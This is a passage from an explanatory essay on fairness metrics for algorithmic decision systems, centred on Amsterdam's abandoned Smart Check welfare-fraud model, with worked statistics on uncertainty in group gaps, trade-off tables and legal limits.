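In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), Abebe and colleagues argue more hopefully that computing can help diagnose social problems and draw attention to them, even when it can't solve them. In a passage Narayanan quotes, they say it can "foreground long-standing social problems in a new way". Narayanan gives two reasons this has worked for algorithms. Bias is hard to measure in the scattered decisions of thousands of managers or judges but much easier to measure in one system that scores everyone, and a gap in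 error rates is easy to grasp. Philosophers disputed whether the COMPAS figures showed unfairness, but Narayanan thinks that debate mattered little to the public, for whom the disparities "seemed to speak for themselves".

He also credits public scrutiny, and sometimes legal action or the threat of it, with several repairs:

- Amazon abandoned a tool for screening CVs after it turned out to be biased against women.
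- British police changed a risk assessment tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.
- Facebook introduced a system to reduce disparities in who sees certain advertisements.

Narayanan says none of this would have happened without such pressure, and calls it a notable achievement of people working on algorithmic fairness. These cases are evidence that attention to disparities can change what organisations do. However, all three organisations changed or dropped a tool. Narayanan doesn't report that Amazon then reformed its hiring, or that the police did anything about poverty in those neighbourhoods. The cases therefore give more support to the defence of metrics as a way to find faults in tools than to Mitchell and colleagues' hope for interventions beyond prediction.

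### Do metrics displace reform?

The two sides agree on a good deal. Nobody in this debate thinks equal error rates are enough to make an institution just. Barocas co-wrote the review by Mitchell and colleagues, the textbook and the paper by Abebe and colleagues. Narayanan, who also co-wrote the textbook, still wants researchers to quantify more of how institutions work, such as the cost of appeals or the harm of a day in jail.

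They disagree about whether attention to metrics makes deeper reform less likely, which is a question of fact. This could happen if officials spent their limited time on audits, or if the public took a good result as evidence that a harmful system was acceptable. But a published disparity could also give reformers a new argument, and both effects could occur in the same city.

Narayanan says it is unclear whether the push for fairness in areas such as hiring is merely ineffective or makes injustice worse. Many scholars claim or imply that small improvements prevent larger ones, but he considers this "hard to test empirically". Companies do benefit from bias audits, which have brought vendors publicity. To show that the audits displaced a better reform, we would also need to know that the reform was likely and that the audits helped to stop it. In the United States, where redistributive policies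 are unpopular, some of the reforms that critics want may have had little chance anyway.

A direct test would compare places that adopted fairness audits with similar places that didn't, and track what each did next. In hiring, researchers could check whether lawmakers later required evidence of validity or gave candidates a right to appeal. The studies of Local Law 144 examined the audits and the employers but made no such comparison, and Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers couldn't even tell whether the law had reduced discrimination. McConvey and colleagues tested adjustments to a model, but didn't study whether better results on a dashboard made the college less willing to hire advisers.

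Researchers could test part of the claim with a survey experiment, much as Fishbane and colleagues tested whether thinking about why people miss court changes the solutions they prefer. One group could read about a racial gap in a tool's false positive rates, and another about the total number of people wrongly jailed because of it. If the first group mostly wanted a corrected tool and the second wanted less detention, that would be evidence that comparisons narrow people's attention. It would not show whether legislators respond the same way.

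## How can practitioners use the metrics without treating them as complete answers?

Amsterdam spent several years and, by its own estimate, about €500,000 on Smart Check, a project to build a model that would fairly select welfare applications for investigation. Officials tested the model for bias, corrected it, tried it on real applicants and then abandoned it. They also gave journalists unusual access to the project, so there is a detailed public record of how they used fairness metrics.

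### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home unannounced. In more than half of these investigations, the city finds no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city designed Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check, hoping to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases.

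The model used 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the model and found weaknesses in the training data. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label depended on subjective judgement.

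As its fairness metric, the city chose the *false positive share*, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other metrics for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (wrong flags / everyone) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (wrong flags / people who did not need investigating) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
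| False discovery rate (wrong flags / all flags) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model's results were worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but worse for Dutch applicants on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

In 2022, the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before adopting a model, and found the opposite pattern.

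The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases labelled investigation-worthy, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between nationality and the label, so the model relied less on inputs correlated with nationality.

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
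|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model in testing | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model in testing | Nearly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

In internal tests, the reweighted model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed scrutiny, and it seemed ready for use. But the gap in false discovery rates had grown substantially, and so had a gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked for differences between parents and non-parents.

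The live pilot lasted about three months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model's gaps by nationality and sex now ran in the same direction as the caseworkers'. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra flags, but it found no clear explanation for the reversed bias.

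The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model during the pilot, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' check. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier decisions, and the applications may have changed since then.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project's manager had wanted about another year to refine the model. The city shelved it altogether in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

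### What did the metrics achieve?

The metrics showed that the model's errors fell more heavily on foreign nationals, which wasn't apparent from the list of inputs because the model didn't use nationality. The metrics also gave officials a reason to stop. Groot Wassink later said that a pilot showing "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. But the model was also failing at its main task, so we can't tell whether the city would have stopped a biased model that saved money.

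The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to discontinue the project in March 2022, before the first bias test. The council argued that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its earlier advice had persuaded the developers to use fewer variables and to drop age, but not to stop the project.

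After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on human bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision".

Amsterdam has since adopted some measures that are more supportive. Since July 2025, it has used a tool to identify people who probably qualify for relief from municipal taxes, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. The city also plans to work more from trust, distinguish deliberate abuse from unintended mistakes, and pay some households compensation automatically, according to a City of Amsterdam policy text. These sources don't connect the changes to Smart Check. The case is therefore good evidence that metrics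 can help end a flawed project, but it doesn't show that they led the city to serve applicants differently.

### Before building a model

Mitchell and colleagues end their review with practical advice under the heading "Ways Forward". They start with the purpose of a decision and the people it affects, and only later come to the model. A practitioner could turn this into a procedure, with some additions from Amsterdam's experience:

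1. State the goal.
2. Ask who enters the population, and why.
3. List the possible actions, including not building a model.
4. Choose metrics by who bears each error.
5. Report the uncertainty in each metric.
6. Look for the cause of a gap before adjusting outputs.
7. Monitor the system after deployment.
8. Record who decided each trade-off.

Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations, more rejections among the people it investigated, equal treatment, and fewer residents falling into debt because they had to repay benefits. It also projected savings of €2.4 million a year. These goals can conflict, since a city that wants to catch more errors may have to investigate more people. An official should say which goal takes priority and what result would count as failure. If the main goal were to pay everyone the right amount with as little intrusion as possible, the city would also have to count the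 people it underpaid.

The goal also determines which outcome the model should predict. An investigation could end in a rejection, a smaller payment or a request to correct paperwork, so the label "investigation-worthy" covered both fraud and honest mistakes. A model that predicts this label can't help the city treat the two differently. Mitchell and colleagues advise choosing outcomes with the limits of the data in mind, and documenting how staff sampled and measured them.

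The model scored everyone who applied for welfare, but its training data covered only people whom staff had previously chosen to investigate, which is an example of selective labels. It also couldn't help people who were entitled to welfare but never applied. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find those people instead.

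The possible actions went well beyond investigating an application or leaving it alone. The city could have:

- phoned applicants about missing documents before calling in investigators
- simplified the form, if many errors came from confusing questions
- hired more staff for personal contact, as a city councillor suggested
- checked a small random sample of applications
- kept the existing process and trained caseworkers to correct their own biases.

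These options also need evidence, because a friendlier procedure might not reduce errors. But the city could have tested several of them in a small trial without predicting anything about individual applicants.

Amsterdam's tax relief tool shows how the choice of what to do with a prediction can change the harm an error does. The tool gives advice only when it predicts that an application will succeed. If it is wrong and an employee follows its advice, the city loses a little money and the applicant receives relief they weren't entitled to. Everyone else gets an ordinary assessment. The remaining fairness concern is delay, since the tool might speed up fewer of one group's eligible applications. The city could check this by comparing the groups' true positive rates.

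### Who bears each error?

In Smart Check, a false positive could subject an applicant to an intrusive investigation and delay their payment. A false negative could also harm an applicant, who might later have to repay money they had already spent. The city focused on false positives because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

The false positive share measures that burden per member of a group, but an applicant who has done nothing wrong may care more about the false positive rate. The percentages for the original model imply that 53% of Dutch applications in the data, and 40% of non-Dutch ones, didn't need investigating. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share from 17.7% to the Dutch figure of 13.7%, the two groups would have been equal on its chosen metric. But the false positive rate would still have been about 34% for non-Dutch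 applicants, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants, because the wrong flags would have fallen on a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

Different metrics reflect different complaints. A community that feels harassed might point to the false positive share, while an honest applicant might point to the false positive rate. A city could report both and explain which one it prioritizes, instead of publishing only the one its correction improved. It should also publish the rates as well as the gaps between them.

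A delayed payment also does more harm to someone without savings than to someone with them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using existing data to account for such differences. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council could have helped decide which delays and intrusions did the most harm. The city might then have included parents among the groups it tested from the start.

### How certain is the gap?

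A gap measured on a few hundred people may be due to chance. For two independent groups of reasonable size, an analyst can calculate an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference between their rates:

difference ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people they are based on.

Women in Amsterdam's pilot were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Even if we assume the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, the strength of this evidence depends on how often each group was wrongly flagged.

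| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (10.0%) | 98 (12.3%) | 2.3 points | −0.8 to 5.3 |
| 240 (30.0%) | 293 (36.6%) | 6.6 points | 2.0 to 11.2 |

In both rows, the women's rate is about 22% higher. The first result could easily be chance, while the second is strong evidence of a real difference. Four times as many applications would halve the width of each interval, which favors a longer pilot, but that would also expose more applicants to a model that might be treating them unfairly.

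The problem is worse for small groups, such as women of one nationality with young children. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that adapts to group size. It compares the group's rate of favourable decisions with the rate for everyone else. If the group and everyone else each have at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions, the test uses a standard formula. Otherwise, it simulates many pairs of rates that fit the data and checks whether zero falls within the middle 95% of their differences.

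The researchers also calculated how much evidence a small group would need to show that it was at a disadvantage:

| Share of the population with an unfavourable decision | Smallest sufficient evidence in the group |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 of 10 people |
| 40% | 8 of 10 people |
| 50% | 9 of 10 people |
| 90% | 35 of 35 people |

In the last row, no group of fewer than 35 people could prove a disadvantage, even if every member got an unfavourable decision. Likewise, if a city flags 10% of all applicants, it can't show that it flags a group of fewer than 35 people less often than others, even if it flags none of them.

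*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) warns that fixed limits, such as the four-fifths rule, cause false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. But statistical tests can also mislead. An auditor who tests 20 groups at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if there are no real differences. Tests can also flag a trivial gap in a very large group and miss a serious one in a small group. A report should therefore give the estimated gap, its confidence interval, and the size of gap that officials decided beforehand would be unacceptable. Reporting no significant difference is not enough if the interval includes gaps that would do real harm.

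When a group is too small to test, staff can still read its members' files, ask them about their experience and collect data for longer.

### Why is there a gap?

Reweighting made the false positive shares nearly equal but didn't show why they had differed. Lighthouse Reports raises the possibility that staff had been quicker to label foreign nationals' applications as worth investigating. If so, the model might have learned their prejudice, and the city would need better labels. The city could have asked several investigators to judge the same past files with names and nationalities removed, and checked how often they agreed.

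Another possibility is that newcomers made more mistakes on the form because they didn't understand the rules. The labels would then be accurate, and a translated form or help with applying might reduce the mistakes. A third possibility is that some inputs, such as the number of addresses on file, were a poor sign of a problem when someone had moved recently. The city could have dropped or replaced those inputs.

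The city had chosen an explainable boosting machine, which makes this last possibility easy to check. The model adds up the contributions of its inputs, so analysts can see which ones raise one group's scores. Ferrara's thesis describes a related test for less transparent models. Analysts train a second model to predict a person's group from the explanations of the first model's decisions. If its predictions are better than chance, inputs contribute differently to the first model's decisions for different groups. This can happen even when the overall rates are equal, for example if one input raises a group's scores and another lowers them by the same amount.

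Amsterdam had some warning that a fairness correction might not last. In October 2020, a researcher, Goedhart, completed a study at the city comparing several methods for making algorithms fairer. She concluded that the methods "don't always deliver on their promises" and that much depends on the quality of the original data, according to CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*.

A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it compares the corrections to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The comparison fits reweighting better, because reweighting gave the model no new information.

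### After deployment

Amsterdam did well to run a limited pilot and check its results. Earlier tests had suggested the correction worked, and a city that relied on them might have used the model for years. Before a pilot starts, officials should write down which results would end it. They should also have caseworkers judge a random sample of applications without seeing the model's scores, including some the model didn't flag. That would reveal errors the model missed and provide a comparison with human decisions made at the same time.

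The tax relief tool sometimes withholds its positive advice from employees, who then assess the application in the ordinary way. The city uses these cases to retrain the tool and keep employees alert. If the city selects the cases at random, it can also use them to measure how the advice changes employees' decisions.

Simple rules need monitoring as well. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency that runs student grants used a basic risk-profiling algorithm that contributed to indirect discrimination, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). The paper describes a method that searches for unequal treatment without demographic data, which public bodies often don't hold. A person still has to work out who is affected by any pattern the method finds and whether the difference is justified.

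Organisations should keep their public records up to date too. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. But the entry still says that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process and chose cases better than staff, and it omits the pilot results, which contradicted both claims.

### How to present a trade-off

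A decision-maker who sees only a fairness metric can't tell what they would have to give up to improve it. In *Learning to be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest starting with the results people want and then finding the policy that comes closest to achieving them. They illustrate this with free rides to court for clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California.

The researchers used records of 22,283 cases to estimate who would miss court without a ride. They assumed that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone given a ride would appear. If the office had $80,000 and tried to prevent as many missed court dates as possible, it would spend an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client. Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more.

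To find a policy that takes account of both aims, the researchers define its value as:

Value = average benefit − Σ λ × |average spending on a group − average spending on everyone|

λ represents how much people care about unequal spending. The sum is over all groups. If λ is zero, only the benefit counts. Few people could name the λ they want, but they can choose between concrete options.

Suppose an office has $3,000 for rides and 1,000 clients. Half live nearby, where a ride costs $10, and half live far away, where a ride costs $20. Within each group, the office first helps the people who would benefit most.

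| Rides for clients nearby | Rides for clients far away | Spending per client, nearby and far away | Extra court appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | $6 and $0 | 120 |
| 200 | 50 | $4 and $2 | 115 |
| 150 | 75 | $3 and $3 | 105 |
| 100 | 100 | $2 and $4 | 92 |

Someone who prefers the second row to the first would give up 5 appearances to narrow the spending gap by $4. If they also prefer the second row to the third, they would not give up another 10 appearances to close the remaining $2. So they value narrowing the gap by a dollar at between 1.25 and 5 appearances. The office can use that range to choose among policies that weren't in the table, or ask about more pairs of options to narrow the range.

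People may also disagree about what should be equal. The rule in the third row equalises spending, while the rule in the last row equalises the number of rides. An office that adopted either rule without looking at the table might give up more appearances than it expected.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues surveyed 136 Americans on this kind of question. Participants read about a place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents lived farther from court. The vast majority would accept fewer court appearances to give Black clients more rides. On average, both Democrats and Republicans gave about half the rides to Black clients, but opinions varied widely within each party. An average can hide that disagreement, so an office that surveys its clients should also report the range of answers.

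This method depends on accurate estimates of what each option would achieve. The researchers assume that every ride leads to an appearance, which is very optimistic given that a trial in Seattle found no clear benefit from free transport. An office should first test whether rides work, and include the uncertainty in the table. The table should also include options from outside the programme. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that discouraging judges from issuing warrants for missed dates might be a simpler and more effective way to keep people out of jail.

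For Smart Check, a similar table could have compared the caseworkers, the original model, the reweighted model and a simpler application form. For each option, it could have listed the number of needless investigations in each group, the errors found, the delays and the cost.

### Who should decide?

In Amsterdam, council members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. By then, officials had chosen a definition of fairness and decided which groups to correct for. One council member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city should have asked the council for a vote instead of just informing it.

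Scantamburlo and colleagues recommend separating two roles. The *prediction-modeler* estimates how likely an outcome is, and the *decision-maker* decides what to do about it. The decision-maker chooses the groups, the fairness metric and how much of the original goal to give up for fairness. The modeller usually lacks the authority and the knowledge of people's circumstances to make those choices. The two still depend on each other for information:

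| From the decision-maker | From the modeller |
|---|---|
| The outcome to predict | Estimated probabilities and their accuracy |
| The groups to compare | A check that the probabilities are right in each group |
| | How each group's members are spread across the range of probabilities |

The modeller should hand over probabilities because the right threshold depends on costs that the model doesn't contain. In an example from the paper, a bank should make a loan only if the chance of repayment is greater than:

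(loss from default + profit from another use of the money) / (profit from repayment + loss from default)

The earlier bank, which gains 1 from repayment and loses 4 from default, had a threshold of 80%. If it could earn 0.5 elsewhere, the threshold would rise to 90%, even with the same applicants. A modeller who delivers only a yes-or-no flag chooses the threshold for the bank.

Smart Check's threshold of 0.56 shows why the scores also have to be correct probabilities. About half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating. If only 7% of ordinary applications were worth investigating, and the two sets were otherwise similar, a score of 0.56 would mean about a 9% chance that an application was worth investigating. An official who read the score as a 56% chance would have approved far more investigations than intended. The modeller is responsible for correcting the scores, and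 the decision-maker is responsible for deciding what chance of a problem justifies an investigation.

The record of a trade-off should name the person who made it, the options they saw and the groups they consulted, so that anyone who disagrees knows whom to challenge. For Smart Check, the record would include who chose the false positive share and why the city corrected for nationality but not for sex.

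### What does the law allow?

The law may prohibit the adjustment that a metric seems to require. Scantamburlo and colleagues explain that the best decision rule that satisfies a fairness metric often has a different threshold for each group. In the United States, such a rule is often illegal. Since 1991, federal law has explicitly barred employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Learning to be Fair* notes that policymakers often can't use race or ethnicity to allocate help either, and may have to consider location or income instead.

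In the European Union, giving an ethnic group its own threshold is generally direct discrimination, unless it falls under a narrow exception such as positive action. Amsterdam used nationality to reweight the training data but not to score applicants, so two people with identical inputs got the same score. This probably carries less legal risk than separate thresholds, but the results could still be unlawful.

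The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires organisations to register and document high-risk systems, including many that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits. The act doesn't prescribe a fairness metric, but it lets developers process sensitive data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias in these systems. Its requirements take effect over several years, so an agency has to check which ones already apply.

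Passing a statistical test therefore doesn't guarantee that a system is legal. Dutch public bodies have published several guides to preventing discrimination, including Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* in 2022. Yet lawyers and data scientists often can't tell how far the statistical methods match the legal test for discrimination, according to TU/e's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026). A modeller should ask a lawyer about a proposed correction before building it, and explain exactly where the system would use information about people's groups.
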